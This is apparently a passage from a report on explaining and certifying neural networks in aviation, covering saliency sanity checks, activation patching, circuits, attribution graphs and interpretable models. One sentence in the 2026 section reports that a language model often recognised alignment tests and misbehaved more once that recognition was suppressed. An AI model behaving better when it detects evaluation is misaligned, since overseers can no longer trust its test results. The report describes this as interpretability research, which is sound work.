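An explanation of a network should change if the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps meet this requirement. They replaced the networks' trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. The networks included Inception v3, a large image classifier, and small networks trained on images of digits and clothes.

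The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive contributions, did not change even when the whole network was random. With integrated gradients, the ranking of the signed scores lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird from the photograph in the map.

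In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has not learned what digits look like, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training, produces similar maps. Such maps could seriously mislead an engineer checking a network that detects runways, because the engineer hopes to see an outline of the runway.

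*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results of the random-weight test depend on the images. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A failure may therefore reflect the test images as much as the method. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since the gradient passed but did no better than guessing on the images of Bilodeau and colleagues. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects, a task closer to what aircraft and cars must do.

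### When methods or models disagree

Applicants who try several attribution methods will often get different answers. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients frequently contradicted one another on four real-world data sets. This is unsurprising because the methods calculate different things. One measures the effect of a small change to the input, another fits a formula and a third averages over a baseline. The disagreement becomes a problem when an applicant reports only the map that looks best.

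Some engineers use only the results on which several attribution methods agree. *LiteInception* (2026), which describes a network that diagnoses faults in light aircraft from sensor readings, applies four methods to 30 correctly classified examples of each fault and treats a sensor as critical only if all four rank it in their top five. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations, uses similar reasoning. Agreement does not prove a cause, but it suggests that the result is not an artefact of one technique. This is reasonable as long as the methods do not share a weakness. LIME and SHAP can agree perfectly on the "both needed" and "either is enough" detectors, and neither set of scores then shows what happens on an unlit runway.

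Input rankings can also differ between models that give the same answers. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose an applicant trains the runway detector twice, and one copy learns to use the lights while the other learns to use the lines. A complete ranking always puts one of these inputs ahead of the other (unlike in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, "complete" does not refer to sums here). A faithful ranking puts the lights first for one copy and the lines first for the other, so it cannot also be stable, because a stable ranking is the same for both copies.

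The result is less of a problem for a single frozen model, because a certifier can give up stability and ask for a faithful feature ranking for the copy that will fly. But an airline may receive a retrained version a year later. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models whose predictions agree can still have different SHAP scores. An explanation approved for the old version is therefore weak evidence about the new one, even if both pass the same tests.

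### Recent tests on safety-critical images

Much of the newer work examines the tests researchers use to judge explanations. They usually use deletion, the pixel-removal test that NIST describes, and take a quick collapse in the network's response as a sign that the map is faithful to the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, warns that the result depends on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

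Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, applied deletion to a pedestrian detector on 300 detections from each of two driving data sets, PIE and JAAD. The maps came from D-RISE, which covers the image with 2,000 random masks and highlights the areas whose visibility correlates with a strong response. Florez-Zela scored each deletion run by the area under the detector's response curve, so a lower score means a more faithful map.

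The scores rose with the strength of the detection, with a correlation of 0.82 in JAAD and 0.70 in PIE. The curve for a strong detection starts high, so the area under it is large whatever the quality of the map. Someone who read the scores only as a measure of faithfulness would conclude that explanations are most faithful for weakly detected pedestrians. When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar strength, the data sets still differed. In the middle of the strength range, maps for PIE scored between 0.034 and 0.048 worse, which is considerable when the group averages ran from 0.039 to 0.200. An applicant who validates a map on images from one place therefore can't assume that it will be as faithful throughout the ODD.

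Agreement with experts is also an unreliable test of an attribution method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* cites a benchmark on chest X-rays in which seven saliency methods all did significantly worse than radiologists. The fault may lie with the methods or with the networks. If a network detects collapsed lungs by the presence of a chest drain, a map that highlights the drain will disagree with the radiologist but correctly show what the network used.

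This literature also uses the word "certified" in a sense that could confuse a certification authority. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers mathematical guarantees that a pixel's place in the map will stay the same under small changes to the image. That is useful against noise, but a stable map can still be wrong about the network, so the paper measures faithfulness separately.

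### Finding faults without proving causes

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this criticism because they only need a method that finds faults. The 2026 paper *Explainable AI: Learning from the Learners* argues that attribution tools can reveal whether a system relies on physically meaningful features or spurious correlations. According to the paper, this will probably matter most for rare, serious events such as mechanical failures, for which there are few test examples.

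In the best-known case, which Cima and colleagues retell, the inventors of LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues) trained a small classifier to tell huskies from wolves. It labelled a husky as a wolf, and the LIME map showed that the classifier had used the snow in the background rather than the animal. Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen the training photographs to produce this fault, so the case demonstrates that a map can expose a known dependence. It is harder to say how often maps expose faults that nobody introduced deliberately.

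Safaei and colleagues ran a more recent test of the same kind, on driving. Developers often test cars on artificial images and want to know whether a network relies on the same parts of an artificial scene as of the real one. Across ten image generators and three networks, similarity between outputs correlated weakly at best with similarity between counterfactual maps. When the researchers planted a known dependence, it was visible in the maps but not in a comparison of outputs. They present the method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate, and limit their claims to that set of images.

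Daedalean's aircraft detector had a real fault of this sort. It mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. The wrong output revealed the fault, and Cima and colleagues write only that explanation methods "could have helped" to find out why it occurred. If a map had highlighted that part, engineers could have tested the cause directly by editing the part out of some helicopter pictures and running the network again. They would not have needed to search every possible group of pixels, which is why the approach of Bilodeau and colleagues takes so much computation.

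Used this way, a map that looks wrong is more informative than one that looks right. Snow in the map is a reason to investigate, but a neat outline of the runway may come from a sound detector or from a method that outlines everything. Cima and colleagues warn that applying the methods blindly may produce no real argument for trusting a system and may create false confidence, and they want engineers to set requirements before choosing a method.

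One proposal sets four tests for saliency maps. The map should change when an untrained network replaces the trained one, and when the network is trained on random labels, as in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The method must not use the correct answer. The map should also behave sensibly on the development images, for example by being brightest around the objects and dark elsewhere. This last test is risky. If a runway detector depends on the approach lights, an accurate map will be brightest at the lights, and an applicant who applied the test would reject the method that revealed the fault.

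Cima and colleagues also point out that many methods explain only detections, although a missed aircraft may be more dangerous than a false alarm. The investigator of the unlit approach has this problem, because the missing lights caused the detector to miss the runway, and occlusion and LIME can only cover up what is already in the picture. A counterfactual example could add the lights and show the detector finding the runway, provided that the program added something like lights and not a faint pattern with the same effect.

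## Can the causes inside a large neural network be found?

Engineers can intervene inside a frozen neural network as easily as on its inputs. They can record every neuron's output for a given image, change any of those values or any weight, and rerun the network with everything else unchanged. Each output therefore already has a complete causal explanation at the level of arithmetic. If the runway detector misses an unlit runway, a printout of the calculation would show every step from pixel brightness to the wrong answer, and engineers could compute the effect of changing any step.

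Nobody could use a printout of a large network's weights, because reading one weight per second, day and night, would take more than eleven days for every million weights. People want a shorter account, in terms they understand, that still predicts what the network will do when someone intervenes on it. Researchers call the search for such accounts mechanistic interpretability. Most of the experiments below used language models, which predict how a text continues, or toy networks, so applying their results to aviation requires some care.

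### Moving a value from one run to another

The basic experiment is activation patching. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input. Suppose the detector gives a photograph of a lit runway a score of 0.9 and a copy with the lights edited out a score of 0.1.

1. They run the detector on the lit image and save every activation.
2. They run it on the dark image and check that it misses the runway.
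3. They run it on the dark image again, but when the calculation reaches one chosen neuron, they overwrite its activation with the value from the lit image. The later layers then carry on as usual.
4. They compare the new score with the other two:

share of the effect restored = (patched score − dark score) / (lit score − dark score)

If the score rises to 0.7, that neuron alone restores 0.6 out of 0.8, or 75% of the effect. The engineers can repeat this for each neuron to trace how information about the lights travels through the network.

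They can also copy values in the other direction, from the dark run into the lit one, to see whether the detection fails. Suppose one neuron carries the edge lines and another carries the lights, and the dark image has neither. If either signal is enough for a detection, restoring one neuron in the dark run brings the detection back, but removing one from the lit run changes nothing. If the detector needs both signals, restoring one does nothing and removing one stops the detection. Patching in both directions can therefore distinguish two detectors that SHAP scored identically.

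The result depends on how researchers set up the experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models with up to six billion parameters, found that changing the measure of success or the method of corrupting the input could lead to different interpretations. It recommends replacing words with other words, because some kinds of corruption seem to make the models behave abnormally. Photographs have no parts that can be swapped as neatly.

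### Circuits and their backups

A circuit is a small part of a network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole. In the best-known search for one, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 144 attention heads, which move information from one word to another. The researchers traced the behaviour to 26 of them. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with average values, the 26 kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". This is a causal result on a trained network, but it explains only one sentence pattern in a model that was small for its time.

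The same study also found that some heads act as backups. Several heads copy the right name into the answer. The researchers expected the model to fail when they switched these off together, but its preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

A tiny version of the runway detector shows why backups are a problem. Let x₂ be 1 when the lights are visible, as before, and add a main neuron h₁ and a backup h₂:

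h₁ = x₂

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − h₁)

f = h₁ + h₂

With the lights on, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output f is 1. If an engineer switches off h₁, the backup neuron h₂ rises to 1 and the output does not change. Switching off h₂ alone doesn't change it either, so an engineer who tests one neuron at a time will conclude that neither matters. Switching off both shows that they do matter, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three to test.

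Halpern's remedy for backup systems works here too. If the engineer holds h₂ at its actual value of 0 and then switches off h₁, the detection disappears. Switching off h₁ alone misses this cause because the backup takes over. But the engineer has to know which neurons to hold fixed, and holding them fixed produces a run that the detector would never perform by itself.

Larger language models also distribute their computation across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still make sense of them, but an investigator is left with a long list of partial causes.

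Published circuits do not always meet the field's standards. A good circuit should reproduce the behaviour, leave out nothing that contributes to it, and include nothing unnecessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned such criteria into statistical tests. Circuits that researchers had built into a model passed, while those discovered in trained models passed to varying degrees.

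### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can start with a guess about the algorithm a network uses, instead of finding the important parts first and interpreting them afterwards. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, is a way to test such a guess by swapping internal states between runs.

Suppose the guess is that the detector works out whether there are lights, works out whether there are edge lines, and reports a runway only if there are both. The engineers choose one image with lights but no lines and another with lines but no lights. By the algorithm, the answer to each is "no runway". They then take the internal state that supposedly stores "lights visible" from the first run and insert it into the second. The algorithm now has both lines and lights, so it predicts "runway". If the network also answers "runway", the swap counts as a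 success:

interchange accuracy = successful swaps / all swaps

This is a harder test than matching outputs, because the network must respond as the algorithm would to a combination that neither image contained. A score of 100% would seem to show what the network is doing.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that an algorithm can match a network perfectly without being identified as the one the network uses. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler steps compute this function, and the researchers wanted to know which one the network used. They tested two candidate algorithms, and both matched perfectly, under a combined total of 159 different mappings onto the network's neurons.

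The researchers got even more answers when they searched for circuits first. They found 85 circuits that computed the function without error, and on average each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they could search only the small final part, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

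One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions, and engineers can build bridges without deciding between them. A certifier can also test whether the detector depends on the approach lights by changing them and observing its output, without knowing which circuit is right. The ambiguity becomes serious when an applicant uses a circuit to predict behaviour on untested images. Like the four rules for lines and lights, which agreed on all the training data, two circuits that agree on every test image may disagree on the next one.

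Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not narrow the choice to one. They concede that they studied toy networks and that the problem may shrink in larger ones, though they think someone would have to show why. One of their results suggests a possible reason: networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations than networks that learned one, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. If this holds more widely, the problem would be worse in aviation, where a detector usually has a single job.

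Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The swapping test requires a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, but the definition doesn't limit how complicated the mapping can be. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then retain all the information about the input, so a flexible enough mapping can itself carry out the algorithm's computation.

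They also demonstrated this in practice with language models whose weights were random, so the models had learned no algorithm that could be found. Interchange accuracy still reached 100% on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John.

The usual defence is to allow only linear mappings, which are weighted sums of activations. Sutter and colleagues agree that this blocks the trick, but point out that it assumes networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes do not. In their experiments, a simpler mapping was enough for a perfect score as training progressed, so the complexity of the mapping does carry some information. This suggests a practical safeguard: an applicant could run the same search on an untrained copy of the runway detector. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained one, the score provides no evidence.

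A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason if the inserted value activates a pathway that is idle in normal operation, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that its explanations still predict and control behaviour. That defence is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help an accident investigator, who needs to know which pathway the detector used on one particular approach.

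### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 to trace how a language model arrives at one particular answer. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate the model's neuron layers using "features". Each feature is a learned pattern that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, and only about a hundred are active for each word or part of a word. The researchers put this imitation in place of the original layers and added correction terms so that its output matched the model's exactly for the text under study. They could then calculate how much each feature contributed to the next:

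contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

The result is a diagram with arrows leading from the words of the text to the answer. In one example, the model had to complete the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", given the first letter, N. In the diagram, three main paths led from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for the first letter of each word to the answer "DAG".

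Without the correction terms, the best imitation of an 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original in about 50% of cases. The researchers had left out easy cases, in which the model was very confident, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text. In the graphs, about 61% of the influence on the answer ran from the text entirely through features that people could examine. The rest passed through error terms, which stand for whatever the imitation failed to capture.

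The graph describes the imitation, so Ameisen and colleagues also intervened on the original model. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature affects another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching features off. The imitation and the original responded similarly one layer after an intervention, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test.

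The work was also slow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary, reports that understanding the circuits for a text of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. The companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts the team tried. At three hours per image, studying 10,000 runway images would take an applicant's engineer more than 15 years, and three quarters of the graphs might still not provide satisfying insight.

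The method's graphs left out how attention selects which earlier words the model uses, a gap that matters for explaining a missed runway. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose "B" because option B was correct, but not how it identified the correct option. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap with a method for explaining attention in terms of features.

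The graphs also show only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. The investigator faces this problem because the detector missed the runway when its "approach lights" neurons did not respond. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of inputs to find features that are active in only one. The investigator could compare last night's lit approach with tonight's unlit one.

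### Explanations that change with the examples

Researchers find a circuit by studying a set of examples, and a different set may yield a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) calls this a core limitation of the field. Using other pictures of the same concept, or rewording the same request to a language model, can change the circuit substantially. The paper also cites work in which explanations looked faithful on the examples used to discover them but failed on new ones.

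A circuit found in the runway detector on clear days may therefore not be the one that detects runways at dusk or in snow. An applicant could check by running the circuit and the full network on new images from across the ODD and counting disagreements. This check is simple, but it needs as many images as a test of the detector itself. To show with 95% confidence that the circuit and the network disagree on fewer than one image in 10,000, the applicant would need about 30,000 independent images with no disagreements.

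*Certified Circuits* proposes guarantees that a circuit will remain stable when the examples change. Such guarantees would remove one source of doubt, but a stable circuit may still omit a backup. The guarantees also cannot make up for a set of examples that includes no unlit runways.

In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that, contrary to its prediction, a classifier built on features people can understand mostly did not hold up better in new conditions than one built on ordinary features.

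### From language models to runway detectors

The table compares a large language model with the two kinds of network that aviation is more likely to use.

| | Large language model | Runway detector | Small avionics network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | Billions of weights | Often millions of weights | Thousands of weights |
| Inputs | Almost any text | Camera images within the ODD | A few measurements, such as height and speed |
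| Meaning of each input | A word or part of a word | The brightness of one point | A physical quantity |
| How to create a contrasting case | Change a word | Edit a photograph or take another | Type in a different number |
| Output | The next piece of text | Positions of the runway's corners | A recommended action or value |

The runway detector has the advantage of a narrow task. The post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) links the difficulty of interpreting a model to the range of inputs it must handle, and engineers can list most of what appears near an airport. If the detector has no attention layers, the gap that Kamath and colleagues worked on also does not arise. The detector's output is harder to explain, because a corner that is a few pixels off may matter as much as a missed runway, and an account that only predicts whether the detector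 will report a runway would not explain the misplaced corner.

The main disadvantage is that the runway detector has no ready-made units like the word "Mary" in a sentence. Someone has to choose which neurons count as "the lights", and Sutter and colleagues have shown how much freedom that kind of choice allows.

Engineers can get most of the causal information about the smallest networks without looking inside them. If a network has five inputs and they try 100 values of each, there are ten billion combinations, which a computer can run in under three hours at a million per second. The resulting table shows what changing any input would do, at least at those values. Méloux and colleagues found their thousands of competing explanations in a network even smaller than the ones for avionics, but someone who has the complete table can mostly ignore them, because the inputs already have names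 and every explanation has to fit the table. No such table can be built for a network that takes camera images, because even a grayscale image of 100 by 100 points has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

### Optimists and pragmatists in 2026

Researchers disagreed more about large networks at the end of 2026 than they had two years earlier. The optimistic case comes from the company Goodfire. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread their early evidence when they concluded that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

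The essay's example closest to aviation is InceptionV1, an image classifier. When Cammarata and others first studied its last layer, they understood almost none of its neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls it the first non-trivial network that he feels he "mostly" understands. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function in each direction of their activation, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

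His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) made a more technical case in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* argues that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond. The team uses AI agents to write the descriptions, which could remove much of the labour that attribution graphs required in 2025. When they kept only the strongest 8% or so of the neurons in the tested parts of one model, its average prediction error rose by 2.9%.

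In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open language models need on each word to stay within the same 2.9%. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. The number matters more than the share to a reader who has to follow the explanation. A safety engineer would also object to the measure, because an average can hide a complete failure on one image in 10,000.

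The large laboratories have become more modest about complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", although it did not rule out success with more time and investment. The team now prefers problems on which partial understanding already helps, and gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not appear to misbehave in any of its alignment tests, but it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted the internal pattern associated with that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%, revealing a problem that the tests alone had missed.

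Anthropic's team followed a year later, shifting its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work that can help safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The post does not say the old goal is impossible. One reason it gives for the shift is that AI systems have misbehaved in ways that call for forensic investigation. People investigating such a case, like accident investigators, need to know what led the system to act as it did.

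Some newer tools are faster but less precise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system that turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic used it when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Training rewards descriptions that let a second model reconstruct the activations but does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. An authority would have to require the same checks, because fluent descriptions are easy to believe even when they are wrong.

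### How close this comes to certification evidence

A certifier of conventional software can ask what every line of code is for. The nearest equivalent for a neural network would be a description of every neuron, and Goodfire's work is the first to make that sound feasible. But if 2–4% of the neurons in a 10,000-neuron detector remained unexplained, 200 to 400 neurons would have no known purpose, and DO-178C does not allow even one such line of code. A description is also weaker than a requirement. "Responds to rows of bright points" may be true of a neuron without showing that the detector needs that neuron, or how the neuron will respond to headlights on a nearby road.

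The figures are also far from those used in aviation. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 87% of an average preference on one type of sentence, and Anthropic's imitation matched the original on half of a set of difficult texts. A runway detector at level C may miss one runway in 10,000 approaches. These figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, but an explanation that leaves out 13% of the behaviour could easily omit the rare failures that the certifier cares about.

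Internal causes are more useful when the claim is narrow. If the engineers suspect that the detector depends on the approach lights, they can write down that hypothesis, patch in both directions, repeat the search on an untrained copy, and test the prediction on images they did not use to find the circuit. If patching restores and removes detections as predicted, they have good evidence that the detector depends on the lights, even if another circuit would fit as well.

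A failed search is much weaker evidence. If the engineers find no pathway from the lights to the output, the detector may not use the lights, a backup pathway may have masked the effect, or the relevant neurons may never have become active on the engineers' images. To rule out unintended behaviour, as expected under EASA's second objective, the engineers would have to exclude the last two possibilities for every feature that might matter.

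## What does transparency mean, and how much of it can a neural network have?

An applicant who cannot explain every neuron in a runway detector can still give a certifier the detector's weights, training images, test results and flight records. People call all of this transparency, but a certifier learns something different from each and must check each differently.

### Three ways to understand a model

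In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three senses in which people call a model transparent. All three concern interpretability more than disclosure.

A model is transparent in the strictest sense if it is simulatable, which means that a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. A small network with five inputs, two layers of ten neurons and one output needs 160 multiplications, which would take a person less than half an hour at ten seconds each. A network with millions of weights that processes camera images would take far too long. Lipton points out that a model's size can matter more than its type, so a very long list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

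An auditor could test simulatability by giving people some inputs and a time limit, then comparing their answers with the model's. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no set protocol for this. Its survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output.

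The second sense is decomposability, in which every input, weight and calculation has a meaning people can grasp. A runway detector's pixels have such a meaning, but most of its weights do not. If an applicant supplies descriptions of neurons, an auditor can test a description by giving someone only that text and asking them to predict the neuron's response to new images. Clear labels can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a simple model may link flu vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include signs of old age or weak immunity.

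The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as decomposable. The small network is a counterexample, at least on Lipton's definitions, because a person can do all 160 multiplications without knowing what any neuron is for.

The third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For a linear model, training provably reaches a single solution. Nobody can prove this for deep networks in general, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) counts the lack of a unique solution against their transparency. An auditor can measure the consequences by training several copies from different starting weights and comparing them on images with the edge lines visible and the approach lights off. Lipton adds that humans are not transparent in any of the three senses.

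### Openness about development and operation

*Transparency and Explainability*, guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, distinguishes explaining the process behind a system from explaining its outcomes. Explaining the process includes saying where the data came from, who chose them, how developers checked their quality and divided them into training and test sets, and how they measured accuracy. Developers can explain all of this for a neural network, because these are facts about people's work. But the applicant cannot list limits that nobody has discovered, and often the only reason for a design choice is that it scored best.

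An auditor can check much of this by sampling. If the auditor relabels 300 randomly chosen images and finds no mistakes, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, since a collection with 1% wrong labels would pass this check only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor can also count the unlit runways, retrain the model from the supplied data to see whether it performs as reported, and test it on images that the applicant has never seen.

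While a system is in service, transparency consists of confidence figures, warnings and logs, which EASA's monitoring and recording objectives already cover. The Alan Turing Institute accepts that developers may be unable to guarantee the accuracy of an individual output, but expects them to show that the system was operating reliably when it produced that output. A detector can warn of low confidence or thick haze, but not of a danger that no monitor measures. If nobody thought to monitor the approach lights, the detector might miss an unlit runway and still report high confidence. An auditor can look for such failures by running the whole system on difficult images and counting the wrong outputs that came without a warning.

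### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build models simple enough to read instead of adding explanations to models that are not. An added explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, while one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and users do not know when.

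Even an imitation that closely matches a model's outputs can mislead, because it may use an input that the original does not. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, using race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data.

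This objection applies to LIME and other methods that imitate a model, but not to experiments on the model itself, such as editing the lights out of a picture and rerunning the detector.

Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, particularly for data in tables whose columns have clear meanings. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three learned rules had similar error rates. They predict an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three. The algorithm that found them minimises

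share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an additional rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. This keeps the list short, but it would also exclude a rule that prevented one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. To keep such a rule, safety engineers would need to make λ very small or give dangerous errors more weight.

Rudin explains such results by arguing that many models usually fit limited data about equally well, and that a large set of good models probably includes a readable one. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an unreadable model when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require developers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

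Later work on tabular data mostly supports this. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off. Their own study compared 16 readable methods only with one another, on 216 data sets. Two methods were usually best at predicting a number, but none was consistently best at choosing between two categories. An applicant who has tried one readable method without success therefore has not shown that an unreadable model is necessary.

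Additive models score each input separately and add up the scores. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they remain competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but lose accuracy when the answer depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. Rudin's weaker proposal would suit small avionics networks that take a few measurements, because trying a readable alternative takes little effort.

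The existence of many good models is also a problem for readable ones. Suppose an additive version of the two-input runway detector calculates a × (lines visible) + b × (lights visible). If lines and lights always agree in the data, any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describes several ambiguities of this general kind and urges caution in calling such models suitable for safety-critical use. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) likewise notes that additive models with similar accuracy can display quite different patterns. A certifier can still read a and b in the model that will be used in flight. If a is 0, the certifier can see that the model relies only on lights and will know to ask about unlit runways.

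### Making image networks partly readable

Camera images are harder, because a short list of rules about single pixels would be useless. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a network into two parts. The first turns the image into concepts that people have named, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts:

image x → concepts ĉ = g(x) → answer ŷ = f(ĉ)

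For a runway detector, the concepts might be "edge lines visible" and "approach lights visible". An engineer can change a concept by hand and see whether the model's output changes. This intervenes on the model's estimate of whether the lights are visible, so it does not show what would happen if the airport switched them off. The part of the model that predicts the concepts from the image is still an ordinary neural network, and Koh and colleagues warn that it can score well on concepts for the wrong reasons if the test images are skewed.

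They graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts from radiologists, and identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Network | Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | The two parts learn separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Joint bottleneck | The two parts learn together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

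Using concepts reduced accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task. Joint training recovered much of the lost accuracy because the network could adjust its concepts to improve the final answer. Such adjustments can also cause information leakage, in which concepts carry information that their names do not suggest.

Suppose the first part of the runway detector outputs 0.9 for "edge lines visible" when the lights are also on and 0.8 when they are off. A person reads both as "lines visible", but the second part can use the difference to detect the lights. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that passing on such continuous values improves accuracy and opens a wide channel for leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage about the answer as

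I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the network's version of it, y is the answer, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. When Parisini and colleagues trained networks with some necessary concepts missing, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. Developers can prevent leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding every concept to 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues also describe a popular design that represents each concept by a list of numbers. On the bird images, its accuracy stayed almost the same when researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so most of the named concepts cannot have been essential to its answers.

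Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that concept lists are usually incomplete and that some leakage is necessary for good results. With only 22 bird concepts, a network without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 additional unlabelled neurons identified 73.3%. The second network recognised the concepts about as well as the first and mostly gave weight to the same ones. Its explanations are partial, but Espinosa Zarlenga considers partial explanations useful.

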